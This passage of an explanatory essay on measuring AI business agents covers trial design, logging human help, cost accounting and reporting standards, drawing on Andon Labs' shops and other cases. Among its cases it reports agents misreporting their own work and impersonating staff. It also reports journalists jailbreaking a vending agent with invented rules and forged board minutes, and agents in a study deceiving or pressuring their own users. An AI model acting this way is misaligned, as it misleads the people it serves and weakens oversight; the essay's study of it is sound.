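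Periods can also affect each other. If an agent gives out discount codes one week, customers will still want them the next. Notes that the agent wrote with the new tool remain in its memory after the tool is removed, so each version needs its own notes. Longer periods reduce these effects but leave fewer periods to randomize. Some changes can't be undone, because customers will remember that haggling once worked even after a shop changes its price check.

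Now take a shop whose model and tools both changed in the same month, as happened in Project Vend. The owner wants to know which change was behind the better results. Comparing spring with autumn can't show this, but the owner can bring the old versions back and run all four combinations, one week each, in a random order, and then repeat this with a new random order three more times. After sixteen weeks the averages might look like this:

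| Average weekly profit | Old tools | New tools |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | −$60 | $40 |
| New model | −$20 | $90 |

The new tools add $100 to weekly profit with the old model and $110 with the new one, an average of $105. The new model adds $40 with the old tools and $50 with the new ones, an average of $45. Each average compares eight weeks with eight others. If weekly profit has a standard deviation of $80 for unrelated reasons, the standard error of each average is 80 × √(1/8 + 1/8), or $40. The gain from the tools is 2.6 standard errors, which is fairly convincing, but the gain from the model is 1.1 standard errors and could easily be luck.

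Profit is so noisy that the owner would need about 100 weeks to have an 80% chance of detecting a $45 gain, and the supplier will have replaced the model several times by then. The owner can instead track things that happen many times a week and that the model affects directly, such as the share of quotes below cost. The owner can also have both models answer the same saved customer requests without sending the replies. These measures don't add up to a profit figure, but they will show within days whether the new model makes fewer of the mistakes that used to lose money.

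### Letting people use the method they know

Surgeons encountered the problem of unequal experience long before software developers did. An ordinary trial of two operations randomly assigns each patient to one of them, and the same surgeon performs both. Most surgeons have done one operation hundreds of times and the other rarely, so the trial compares an expert with a beginner, which usually puts the newer operation at a disadvantage. An expertise-based trial instead randomly assigns each patient to a surgeon who is expert in the first operation or to one who is expert in the second, so surgeons perform only the operation they know well.

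METR's first trial used the ordinary design. Its developers had years of practice working on their projects without AI, and only one or two had used Cursor for more than a few dozen hours. An expertise-based version would randomly assign each task either to a developer who works with agents every day or to one who doesn't.

The two designs can give opposite answers that are both correct. Suppose the lamp shop's experienced staff answer 12 emails an hour on their own and 8 with an agent that is new to them, while assistants who have used the agent for a year answer 15 with it. The ordinary trial finds that the agent slows people down by a third, and the expertise-based trial finds that agent users are 25% faster. An owner who will give the agent to the current staff next Monday needs the first result, while an owner deciding how the shop should work in two years needs the second.

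An expertise-based trial would also have led to fewer refusals in METR's study, because it randomizes tasks and lets all developers keep their preferred way of working. METR considered randomizing by developer, so that each would use AI for everything or for nothing, but expected this to drive away even more of those who won't work without AI.

The comparison needs tasks that either group could take on. A courier claim will do, but a fault in a program that one person has maintained for five years won't, since handing it to a stranger would measure familiarity with the program. People who took up agents early might also have been quicker to begin with, and assigning tasks at random doesn't remove that difference. The shop can reduce it by testing everyone's knowledge of the job beforehand and choosing groups with similar scores. Since each operator works in only one group, the penalty for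 grouped results also applies in full. With ten operators in each group, 400 emails are equivalent to 138 independent ones.

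## Recording and pricing human help

If nobody records what people did while the agent was working, their help is counted in the agent's score, and the trial can mislead even when it compares the right groups.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, writes that the premise of Andon Labs' first machine was that an agent would run a business with no human input. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* covers seven such machines and lists a good deal of human work. For a fee, staff ordered goods and restocked the machines. They also paid refunds by hand, stopped at least one unsuitable email from going out, and reminded agents of their profit goal when customers had talked them out of it. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit "despite regular intervention".

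Some of this help is unavoidable, because an agent can't lift a box. The rest happens because the people nearby don't want the business to collapse. One agent sold everything, including a Tesla Cybertruck, at $1 during a "happy hour", and estimated that the goods would cost $493,345 against $40 of revenue. When somebody questioned the finances, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and then cancelled orders. The machine's accounts alone would hardly show this human involvement.

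### A scale of interventions

| Intervention | At the lamp shop | Does a hands-off claim survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical labour the agent requests | Packing a lamp for the courier | Yes, if the worker only follows the request and the agent's budget pays for it |
| Approving payments | Clicking "pay" on a $60 refund | Yes, if the approver applies a rule written before the start |
| Answering questions | Telling the agent when the warehouse opens | Yes, for facts that any supplier would give, but not for advice |
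| Correcting errors | Rewriting a reply that promises the wrong refund | No |
| Rescuing a run | Refilling an account that the agent has emptied | No |
| Halting a run | Switching the agent off after it spams strangers | Yes, but the run counts as a failure |
| Changing the setup midway | Adding a refund tool in week three | No, and a new period begins |

A useful way to tell routine labour from error correction is to ask whether a stranger with no opinion about the business would have done the same thing. A stranger can pack a lamp, but refusing a refund because it looks unwise takes judgement, which is part of what the trial was supposed to measure. An approver who blocks bad purchases is therefore correcting errors, whatever the job is called. The team should also agree beforehand how to handle faults unrelated to the agent, such as a power cut.

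A trial that can no longer be called hands-off can still be useful. If the assistant corrected replies for an hour each morning, the shop has tested an agent with an hour of checking a day, which may be the setup it plans to use. Bottleneck Labs' two halted runs still count as hands-off results, and both results were bad.

### The log

Each intervention gets one line in a log, which the person writes straight away.

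| Time | Person | Reason | Minutes | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 9:10 | Assistant | Agent asked for an order to be packed | 6 | None on the agent's decisions |
| Mon 11:25 | Assistant | $60 refund, under the written limit | 1 | None |
| Tue 14:05 | Owner | Agent was about to refund a lamp bought 14 months ago | 8 | Saved $85, and the case counts as unresolved without help |
| Thu 16:40 | Supplier's engineer | Order lookup rejected dashes | 45 | Period 1 ends |

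If the shop's people cost $25 an hour and the engineer $60, these four entries cost about $51, including $45 for the engineer. The effect column takes the most care to fill in. The person helping should save what the agent was about to do before changing it, because nobody will remember later whether the original reply was wrong or only clumsy.

The log can be used to score the agent with and without human help. Suppose the agent resolves 700 of 1,000 emails, and a person corrected 60 of those. The score is 700 with help and 640 without it. The lower score may be slightly too low, because some of the 60 might have turned out fine without correction.

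A log should also show how long the agent waited for help. Andon Labs' staff once left an agent's refund requests unanswered, and the agent wrote pages of notes about a "nuclear" payment crisis. If people answer within a minute during a trial but take up to a day afterwards, the agent may behave differently than it did in the trial.

The agent shouldn't keep this log itself. In Andon Labs' report, an agent on GPT-5 described in detail a nonexistent tool for filling Amazon shopping carts. Lichtenberg describes another agent, Vendo, that recorded items as bought when it hadn't bought them.

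### Freezing versions

During a measured period, nobody changes the model, the instructions, the tools or the rules for memory. If a change can't wait, the team ends the period, records the change and its date, and starts a new period.

Without this rule, the average combines results from different versions of the agent. Suppose the lamp shop's agent resolves 60% of 560 emails in its first two weeks, an engineer repairs the order lookup, and the agent resolves 80% of the next 560. The average is 70%, but neither version resolved emails at that rate. The shop would be buying the repaired agent, and the evidence for that agent is the second 560 emails, not all 1,120.

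Comparing clearly marked periods before and after a change can still make the change look more effective than it was. Teams usually step in after a bad week, and a week that was bad by chance tends to be followed by a better one even if nothing changes. Planning the dates of changes in advance avoids this.

### Andon Market

Luna, the agent at Andon Labs' San Francisco shop, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, hired a muralist and recruited the staff, according to Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026). The clerks greet customers and restock the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Andon Labs employs the clerks, and its own staff handle personnel matters, such as arranging pay when Luna cancels a shift, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний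 інтелект*, which draws on Bloomberg. etailment reports that the company has had to step in several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour rules.

The clerks also do more than follow Luna's requests. "I have to boss the boss more than in a normal situation," one of them, Kaia Rivera, told the New York Times, as quoted in Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. According to Slashdot, another clerk, Felix Carson, sometimes ignores Luna's instruction to check something in the back because that would leave the sales floor unattended. Both are correcting Luna's errors, and the shop would have had different results if its clerks had done exactly as Luna asked.

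The dismissal in August shows how much a person can contribute with a reminder. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store* reports that Luna first suggested a formal warning, even after Andon Labs had pointed it back to its attendance rules, and recommended dismissal only after further guidance. Staff then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Andon Labs wrote that Luna "needed a nudge from us", as quoted in Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026). Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, thinks the people behind the project led Luna to the decision. On the scale above, this was a correction, so the dismissal is not evidence of what Luna would do alone; if anything, Luna would have kept the employee.

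Accounts of the months before also differ. Stan reports that Luna had issued progressive warnings and arranged extra training. Entrepreneur reports that staff were late 27 times and that Luna's only response each time was some version of "no worries". The warnings may have concerned other conduct, or people at the company may have given them. A dated log would resolve the discrepancy.

Two weeks after the opening, someone on Hacker News asked for such a log, separating human decisions from the AI's. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice, answered with examples. Luna had approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards without asking anyone, and had reported a broken checkout tool to "the Board". A list of examples can't show what share of the decisions Luna made, or how many hours the Board spent.

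The financial figures are also hard to interpret. Luna estimated that the shop would break even at about $500 a day, or $15,000 a month. That is close to its estimate of $14,300 in monthly running costs. Observer reports that estimate alongside revenue of $6,000 to $8,000. Rent is $7,500, and two full-time clerks at $20 an hour would cost about $6,900, for a total of $14,400. The break-even estimate therefore seems to leave nothing for the goods. If goods cost half their selling price, the shop would need to sell about $950 worth a day.

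Entrepreneur reports that the shop was "down $62,000" after four months, while Slashdot quotes a balance of $60,000 a month later, which is a loss of only $40,000. The larger figure may include the roughly $20,000 that Andon Labs pays Anthropic for the model, or "down" may be a mistake for "down to". Neither account gives the hours Andon Labs' staff put in. At $60 an hour, even five hours a week would add about $6,500 to the costs over five months, almost a third of the shop's revenue of about $20,000.

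### The café in Stockholm

The Stockholm café opened in mid-April with an agent named Mona in charge. Mona worked through the lease, advertised for baristas, interviewed applicants, hired two and negotiated with suppliers, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. The baristas make the coffee. A woman from Andon Labs who lives nearby looks after the till and the technical side but rarely visits, according to Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026).

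The baristas also help Mona recover from mistakes. Mona missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times and placed expensive emergency orders, one of which arrived at 5 a.m. and brought a barista in on his day off. It ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, until the staff explained that they would probably explode. Some corrections didn't last. After being told to stop signing emails to the city's alcohol licensing department with an Andon Labs employee's name, Mona did it again with another employee's name.

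In June, a screen in the café showed 18,486 of the original 300,000 kronor left. By then Andon Labs had replaced Google's Gemini with GPT-5.5 to compare how the two models ran the café. The barista noticed that the old Mona was relaxed, while the new one counted boxes and asked why a table hadn't ordered cinnamon buns.

We can't tell from the balance which model was the better manager. In May, while Mona still ran on Gemini, less than $5,000 (about 47,000 kronor) of the budget remained, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). If both figures refer to the same budget, some 90% of the loss came before the switch to GPT-5.5. But Gemini also had to open the café. The screen started counting a month before the first sale, and one early bill was a deposit of $13,000, or about 123,000 kronor. If the deposit came out of the budget and is eventually returned, the café will recover over two-fifths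 of the loss. GPT-5.5 took over the staff, the suppliers and a nearly empty account. Nextgov's reporter found most of the menu unavailable, which may be because the manager was careless or because it had little money for stock.

Marking the change as a new period is therefore necessary but not enough. Andon Labs could have topped up the account to the same level for the second model, or switched between the two models every few weeks in random order. Andon Market has the same problem, because its model has also changed and Andon Labs plans to keep trying new ones throughout the three-year lease.

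### Varying how much a person takes part

The businesses show that people help, but not how much the help is worth. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HAS-BENCH*, tested this by giving agents the same tasks with different amounts of human participation. There are five levels:

- full automation, with no human involvement;
- minimal input, where the agent asks only at key points;
- equal partnership, with regular back-and-forth;
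- agent-assisted work, which the human leads;
- human-driven work, in which the agent only assists.

People can take part by supplying missing information (clarification), correcting intermediate work (feedback), and approving or vetoing actions (control). Five models attempted tasks from retail, telecom, airlines, research, coding and bargaining.

Moving from full automation to equal partnership led to success on up to 65.4% of the tasks that had failed and raised the task score by up to 36.7 points, though typical gains were smaller. Giving humans still more authority brought smaller gains, and sometimes losses.

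In one example, an airline customer asks for the cheapest flight the day after. Working alone, the agent changes the booking without permission and keeps the customer's business-class cabin, although the customer wants economy. As an equal partner, the agent asks about the cabin and gets it right. When the human leads, the result is also right but takes 50% more turns.

Much of the benefit in this example comes from a fact that the first agent never received, and a complete initial request would also have supplied it. A team should therefore read the clarifying questions in its log before concluding that its agent needs supervision. If twenty customers' cases needed the same answer, the team should add it to the instructions, which may reduce the help needed in the next period.

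Help can also change how an agent behaves. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) had each of eight models play seven negotiation games, 100 times per game with a user present and 100 times without, for a total of 11,200 negotiations. Another AI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the user. When no user was present, the agent read a description of the user's preferences. When one was present, the agent had to ask about those preferences, could consult the user during the bargaining, and needed the user's consent to the final deal.

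| User | Change in payout compared with no user |
|---|---|
| Takes part throughout | +13.7% |
| Takes part only in the opening conversation | +7.0% |
| Present, but sends only neutral stock messages | −0.3% |

The gain was largest in simple haggling over a price, at 35.8%, and close to zero in two games where both sides could profit by trading different items. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 19.0%, while Claude Sonnet 5 gained 1.7%, which could be due to chance.

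Agents with a user also behaved worse. Misconduct towards the other side, such as false claims or invented urgency, roughly doubled, and the increase persisted when the user said nothing of substance. In 14.3% of games, the agent misled or pressured its own user, for example by threatening to close a deal unless the user objected within two minutes, though the game had no time limit. This rate is less informative than the doubling, because an agent with no user can't mistreat one.

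Pan and colleagues used an AI judge to identify the misconduct, and both sides of each negotiation ran on the same model, so the rates may differ elsewhere. But an observer who types "I'll leave it to you" can change the agent's conduct without changing the profit. A log should therefore record when people were in the conversation, even if they didn't intervene. A trial of how an agent treats customers needs some periods when nobody from the company is in the chat.

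### When the other side tries harder

Customers, staff and reporters affect the result too, and the team doesn't control how hard they try. In November 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put a version of the office shop from Project Vend in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. Joanna Stern, the columnist who stocked the shelves and logged the goods, describes the test in an article that To Vima republished.

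The agent, Claudius, stuck to its rules while only a handful of colleagues were in the chat. Then Stern opened the chat to nearly 70 journalists. One sent more than 140 messages and persuaded Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and Claudius declared a free-for-all. Another invented a company rule, and Claudius cut every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and gave them away. The business was soon more than $1,000 in debt. The journalists returned the PlayStation. This was a rescue in the sense used above, and without it the loss would have been larger.

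After a week, Anthropic brought in a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the chief executive, Seymour Cash. For a while the shop stopped giving items away. Then the reporter behind the Soviet story produced a forged document and fake board minutes that suspended Cash's authority, and everything was free again. Andon Labs ended the test after three weeks.

The test is good evidence that determined people could fool this agent, but poor evidence of how much money the agent would lose in an ordinary office. At a minute each, 140 messages take over two hours, and few people would spend that long to get free crisps. The second version also faced a harder test than the first, because the reporters had already had a week's practice.

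Before a conference in June 2026, about 25 Fortune staff tried to make Vendo misbehave and mostly failed. It rejected a forged letter on hotel stationery and refused to buy firearms or marijuana. That may reflect progress, but there were fewer attackers, and they often asked for things models are trained to refuse. A request to buy a PlayStation for "marketing purposes" is a better test of business sense.

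Attackers' interest fades with time. Andon Labs' 2025 report describes several attempts to fool the agent on most days at each of its machines. Most of the machines are in the offices of AI companies, where trying to fool an agent is a popular pastime. Petersson told Fortune that after six months the first machine was doing so well that it became "a bit boring". The agent could have improved, or customers could have lost interest in fooling it. To tell which, a team can have testers repeat the same thirty attempts each month and count how many succeed, and use the log to count the attempts customers made on their own.

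The people an agent deals with can also raise its score. Andon Labs' report notes that well-meaning customers helped keep agents on track. One customer paid Mona $952 in advance for 300 coffees to give away, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. Together these deals made up 27% of the café's revenue of about $4,660 in its first two weeks, if that revenue includes both. Few people would make the same offers to an ordinary café, so a forecast of its income should leave them out.

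### Fixed and running effort

The last step is to calculate from the log whether the agent saves more work than it takes. Suppose a company's help desk gives an agent 1,000 customer requests. The agent resolves 700 and saves the staff 10 minutes on each, or about 117 hours in total. Setup took 60 hours and supervision took 40, so the company has gained about 17 hours.

Setup is *fixed effort*, which the company spends once, however many tickets arrive. Supervision is *running effort*, which grows with the number of tickets. At 10,000 tickets, the same setup still costs 60 hours, supervision costs 400, and the savings are 1,167 hours:

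gain = tickets × (minutes saved − minutes of supervision) / 60 − setup hours

Each ticket saves 7 minutes on average, because the agent resolves seven in ten, and takes 2.4 minutes of supervision.

| Tickets | Hours saved | Supervision | Setup | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 58 | 20 | 60 | −22 |
| 1,000 | 117 | 40 | 60 | 17 |
| 10,000 | 1,167 | 400 | 60 | 707 |

The agent takes about 780 tickets to save as many hours as its setup took, so a pilot that stops at 500 shows a loss, even though the agent would save a net 707 hours in a year of 10,000 tickets. A short pilot also measures operators while they are still learning. Reporting setup and running effort separately would fix this by letting each reader put in their own number of tickets.

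A person still has to handle the 300 tickets the agent failed on, and must first read what the agent wrote. If the reading takes 2 minutes per ticket, the gain at 1,000 tickets falls from 17 hours to 7. The value of an hour also depends on whose time it is. If an engineer at $60 an hour did the setup and the agent saves time for staff at $25 an hour, the company has spent $3,600 to save about $1,900 at 1,000 tickets, and it needs about 1,900 tickets to recover the money. A new model may also need a new setup, which would repeat the fixed effort.

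A pilot staffed by the vendor overstates the gain instead. Suppose the vendor's engineers do 40 of the 60 setup hours and 30 of the 40 supervision hours, and nobody logs them. The company counts 117 hours saved and 30 hours of its own work, a net gain of 87 hours, and expects to gain about 1,050 hours at 10,000 tickets. If it has to do all the work itself, it will gain 707 hours. If its own staff also get only 60% of tickets resolved, because the vendor's engineers were better at spotting mistakes, it will gain 540 hours, about half of what it expected.

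The buyer can reasonably leave the vendor's setup hours out of the total cost if every customer gets them as part of the price. Supervision hours are rarely included in the contract, so the buyer should ask for the vendor's log and count each hour at what it would cost to replace.

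## Writing the report and reading other people's

A log shows how much people helped the agent, but a buyer also needs to know which model ran, how long engineers tuned it and what the staff would have achieved without the agent. A report that covers eleven points gives the reader enough to interpret the result, and most of the points take one line each.

| What the report states | What goes wrong without it |
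|---|---|
| The claim, as the team wrote it before the start | The team can choose a claim that fits the result |
| Model version, provider and settings | Nobody can repeat the test once the model changes |
| Scaffold and prompts | Readers credit the model with what the tools did |
| Effort: hours, versions tried, computing | Buyers expect the best of twenty versions from their first |
| Operators: how many, and how the team chose and trained them | A firm of beginners expects experts' results |
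| Interventions | Readers count people's work as the agent's |
| Comparison | A 70% success rate sounds good even if the staff manage 95% |
| Number of runs, with uncertainty | A lucky week looks like ability |
| Full costs, including staff time | The supervision may cost more than the agent saves |
| Changes during the trial | The average mixes two different agents |
| Who paid for the trial, who ran it and who graded it | Readers can't tell who stood to gain from a good score |

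The second entry includes the provider because the same model may have materially different capabilities depending on who serves it, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns. For example, one provider might limit how much text the model can read at once. The fourth entry matters because good elicitation can improve performance as much as training with five to twenty times the compute, according to research that the AI Security Institute cites.

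Suppliers often refuse to publish their prompts because competitors could copy them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar problem in reporting tests of whether AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, where some details are too dangerous to publish. Under this standard, the developer gives those details to an independent third party and includes that party's statement in the report. A supplier could likewise let an outside engineer read its prompts and confirm that they contain no answers to the test emails.

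### A completed report

A report on a typical-use trial at the lamp shop might look like this.

| Entry | The lamp shop's trial, 9 March to 5 April |
|---|---|
| Claim (1 March) | Typical use: the agent resolves at least 70% of its emails over four weeks, with one assistant checking replies for an hour each morning |
| Model | Model A, February release, on its developer's own service, medium reasoning setting |
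| Scaffold | The supplier's standard product plus two pages of shop rules (attached) |
| Effort | 16 hours; three versions, each tried on 30 old emails |
| Operators | One assistant with six years in the shop, new to agents, who had only the supplier's written guide |
| Interventions | 47 corrected replies, 19 approved refunds, one repair by the supplier's engineer (log attached) |
| Comparison | A coin flip sent one email of each pair to the agent and the other to staff working as before, who resolved 476 of 560 (85%) |
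| Runs | One. The agent resolved 383 of 560 (68%, give or take 4 points), or 336 (60%) without the corrected replies |
| Costs | $400 for setup, $700 for checking, $45 for the repair, $56 for computing. The agent saved about 38 hours of staff time, worth $958 |
| Changes | The engineer repaired the order lookup on the evening of 16 March. The agent resolved 91 of 160 emails (57%) before that and 292 of 400 (73%) after |
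| Who paid and ran it | The shop ran the trial and paid for everything except the supplier's fee of $120 per four weeks, which the supplier waived. The owner graded all replies without knowing who had written them |

The claim failed because 68% is less than 70%. The supplier would prefer to quote the 73%, which is a better guide for a new customer who will get the repaired lookup, but that figure comes from 20 days instead of the 28 the owner had planned. With both figures in the report, readers can decide which one applies to them. The margin of 4 points covers only chance differences in which emails arrived, since the shop tested a single assistant.

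The last row changes the financial result. The trial cost $1,201 and saved $958, but $445 of the cost was for setup and the repair, which the shop won't pay for again. The remaining cost is $756 every four weeks, so the shop gains about $200 in that time and recovers the $445 in about nine weeks. Once the supplier charges its $120 fee, the gain falls to about $80 and recovery takes about 22 weeks.

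### What existing standards ask

Medical researchers have long had to report on treatments that depend on the skill of the person delivering them. Journals expect reports of randomised trials to follow the CONSORT checklist, whose 2025 version has 30 items, including where the team registered the trial and who delivered the treatment. Boutron and colleagues wrote an extension for treatments other than drugs, such as surgery and psychotherapy, and revised it in 2017. CONSORT-AI (2020) adds 14 items for trials of AI systems. DECIDE-AI (2022) is the closest fit for a company pilot because it covers the smaller live studies that come before a full trial, in which doctors use an AI system's advice on real patients.

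For AI evaluations, STREAM has 28 criteria. NIST published its draft guidance on benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, in January 2026, and the International Network's July guidance still refers readers to that draft.

| Standard | On effort | On operators | Missing for commercial agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONSORT extension for non-drug treatments | How the team standardised the treatment | Qualifications and experience, number in each group, patients per provider | Software versions and tuning |
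| CONSORT-AI | Version of the system, but not the hours spent on it | Expertise that users need | Cost of building and supervising the system |
| DECIDE-AI | Changes to the system during the study | How users trained, and how quickly they learned | Agents that act without a person's approval |
| STREAM | Prompts, tools, scaffold, computing limits | Only the people in the human comparison group | Interventions, customers and costs |
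| NIST's draft | Settings, and how evaluators adjusted them | Nothing, since automated tests have no operators | Long jobs that people take part in |

Under the extension for non-drug treatments, a trial report should give the number of providers and the number of patients each one treated, and state whether the analysis accounted for the grouping of patients by provider. A commercial report needs the same two numbers so that readers can work out the effective sample size.

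A developer can receive full marks under STREAM without stating how many hours evaluators spent on elicitation in general. STREAM suggests time spent as a way to describe attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and otherwise mentions person-hours only in its sample text. In that sample, six full-time researchers work for eight weeks and outside specialists add 160 hours, which comes to 2,080 hours with a 40-hour week.

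STREAM's sample text also contains a format that commercial reports could copy. An invented model scores 47.3% in the standard setup, 52.6% with extra scaffolding, and 63.7% with the extra scaffolding, a higher computing limit and the best of five answers. Readers can see how much the score depends on effort. But the last step changes two things at once, so they can't tell how much each contributed to the 11-point gain. A supplier could report its agent's score after 0, 20 and 100 hours of tuning, and a shop with 20 hours to spare would know which figure to expect.

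In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton researchers argue that NIST's draft concentrates too much on average accuracy. They tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability improved only slightly. They recommend running each task several times, rewording the instructions, and reporting the worst outcomes as well as the average.

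Repeated runs would help the lamp shop decide which emails need a person's attention. Suppose the agent handles the same 50 saved emails five times and fails on 13 of them each time. If it always fails on the same 13, perhaps all about courier claims, the shop can send such emails to a person. If it fails on a different 13 each time, the assistant has to check every reply. The average success rate is 74% in both cases. At 10 cents an email, the five runs cost $25.

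The Princeton researchers also want reports to state whether a person will check the agent's work. An agent that is right 90% of the time may be good enough to assist someone but unfit to work alone. NIST has since released a second draft, AI 200-2, which ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes as a four-stage method for organisations that build their own assessments. This method suits a company with an unusual job for its agent better than a standard benchmark does. The comment period closed on 6 October (NIST, 2026).

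Outsiders can also apply a checklist to reports written without it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies STREAM to three model reports that AI developers published before the standard existed. Readers can check commercial results against the list of eleven entries in the same way.

### An advertising agency's 82% saving

Between December 2025 and January 2026, the advertising agency Butler/Till tested an agent on a campaign for the brewer Geloso Beverage Group. It worked with PubMatic, which sells advertising space for publishers. Buyers usually reach such sellers through a demand-side platform, an intermediary that charges a fee. According to Digiday's *Butler/Till's first agentic media buying tests cut media and supply chain costs*, staff wrote a brief, and the agency's agent, which ran on Claude, passed the requirements to PubMatic's agent.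 That agent proposed advertising space, staff approved it, and PubMatic's existing systems completed the purchase.

The agency and PubMatic reported that supply-chain costs fell by 82%, the advertisement appeared 40% more times, and the price per thousand appearances fell by 30%. The last two figures are nearly the same finding, because if each appearance costs 30% less, the same money buys 1/0.7, or about 1.43 times as many.

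The 82% can account for the other figures if fees used to take a large enough share of the budget. Call that share f. If the advertising space itself cost the same as before, the extra appearances come from money that no longer goes on fees:

(1 − 0.18f) / (1 − f) = 1.40

This gives f ≈ 0.33, so fees would have taken about 33% of the budget before and 6% afterwards. If they took less than 33%, some of the gain must have come from cheaper or different advertising space.

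Digiday gives no baseline for the 82% saving. It could be an earlier Geloso campaign, the agency's usual fees or an industry average. It is also unclear how much of the saving is due to the agent, because much of it came from avoiding the demand-side platform, and a person could also have bought directly from PubMatic. The fair comparison is with a member of staff who does so. Harry Tong, a PubMatic director, says the agent lets buyers buy this way without expert knowledge. If so, its benefit is that ordinary staff can do an expert's job, and a trial could test this by timing ordinary staff with and without it.

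The agency declined to disclose the budget. Under the calculation above, the saving is about 27% of the budget. On a $10,000 campaign, that is $2,700, which pays for 45 hours of an engineer's time at $60 an hour. Building and supervising the agent could easily have taken longer. On a $1 million campaign, the saving is $270,000, and the engineer's time is a small expense by comparison.

Digiday's account only partly fills in most of the eleven entries. It names Claude but not the version, mentions staff approvals but not how many there were, and omits the hours of setup and the number of people involved. PubMatic reports that setting up a campaign took 98% less time in its own tests, which would cut five hours to six minutes, but it's unclear whether this includes writing the brief and waiting for approval. The evidence on quality is better, because the verification firm Jounce independently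 audited the campaign and found that less than 1% of it ran on sites that exist mainly to show advertisements. None of the results shows whether Geloso sold more drinks.

### The report behind "95% of AI pilots fail"

Fortune (2025) reported in August that about 5% of companies' generative AI pilots achieved rapid revenue growth, while the vast majority had little or no measurable effect on profit. Its source was *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report from MIT's NANDA initiative with Aditya Challapally as lead author. Fortune gives the sample as 150 interviews with leaders, a survey of 350 employees and 300 public AI deployments. But the report lists interviews with people from 52 organisations, survey answers from 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and about 300 public projects.

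The report's chart of how far companies got with custom AI tools starts from all organisations, including those that never tried one. Out of every 100 organisations:

| Furthest stage with a custom AI tool | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Never evaluated one | 40 |
| Evaluated one but ran no pilot | 40 |
| Ran a pilot but did not reach production | 15 |
| Reached production | 5 |

Twenty organisations ran a pilot and five succeeded, so 75% of the pilots failed. For general chatbots such as ChatGPT, 50 in 100 organisations ran a pilot and 40 put the tool into use, so 20% failed. The report's summary also uses the same 5% as the share of organisations that get any return and as the share of pilots that earn millions. One number is unlikely to be right for all three claims. The report also finds that about two-thirds of projects with outside partners reached deployment, compared with one-third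 of those that companies built themselves. That can't be true if 95% of all pilots failed to reach deployment.

The definition of success varies too. In the chart, a custom tool counts as a success if users or executives reported a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. In the methods section, success means use beyond the pilot with measurable indicators, and the researchers measured returns six months after the pilot. A tool that saved time could therefore count as a failure if the company never measured the savings. The research ended in June 2025, so a pilot with six months of results had to finish by December 2024. The models in those pilots are now about two years old.

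If the chart rests on the 52 interviews, 5% is about three organisations, and the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 16%. About ten of the 52 would have run a pilot, and with three successes among ten, the 95% interval for the pilot success rate runs from 7% to 65%. Challapally and colleagues describe their figures as directionally accurate, because they come from interviews and not from company accounts.

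The report is reasonable evidence that many companies struggled to get custom AI tools into regular use in early 2025. It gives little evidence about why, because it doesn't record how many hours each company spent on setup, how many versions it tried or who operated the tool. Outside partners may have succeeded more often because their engineers had more practice, or because companies gave them the easier jobs. Readers should also know that NANDA, which wrote the report, develops infrastructure for networks of AI agents, and that the report recommends systems of that kind.

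### Which results become public

Vendors have good reason to publish successes but not disappointments. PubMatic was running tests with "upwards of 10" agencies and declined to name any besides Butler/Till. Butler/Till may have finished first, or it may have had the best result. Suppose ten agencies tried the system, and their savings averaged 40% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The best of the ten would be expected to save about 71%, so a reader who saw only that result would greatly overestimate the typical saving.

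Failures are more likely to become public when they are funny. Many more people have probably read about the vending machine that gave journalists a PlayStation than about the same company's first machine, which was running well enough after six months that its makers found it boring. Most pilots end with a modest gain or no clear result, so there is little reason to write about them. A calculation with invented numbers shows how this affects a reader's impression.

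| Result | Pilots | Chance of publication | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear success | 150 | 20% | 30 |
| Modest or unclear | 600 | 1% | 6 |
| Dull failure | 230 | 1% | 2 |
| Amusing failure | 20 | 75% | 15 |

In this example, 57% of the published pilots are clear successes and 28% are amusing failures, but among all pilots the shares are 15% and 2%. Even someone who reads every published account learns almost nothing about the 600 ordinary pilots, because the same filter applies to all the accounts. It also applies to the 300 public projects in the NANDA report, since companies chose which projects to announce.

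Medical researchers have measured this effect. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) looked at 74 trials that drug companies had registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency judged 38 of them positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36, journals published three as negative and 11 in a form that made them look positive, and 22 were never published. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) looked positive, while the agency had judged 51% of all the trials positive. Turner and colleagues could count the unpublished trials only because the companies had to register all of them.

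### Registering a trial

To register a trial, a team records a dated plan before the trial starts, in a place where the team can't quietly edit or delete the plan. Outsiders then know the trial exists and can ask what happened if no result appears. They can also compare the published claim with the original one. If PubMatic and its partners had registered all ten or so tests, a reader could now count how many had reported results.

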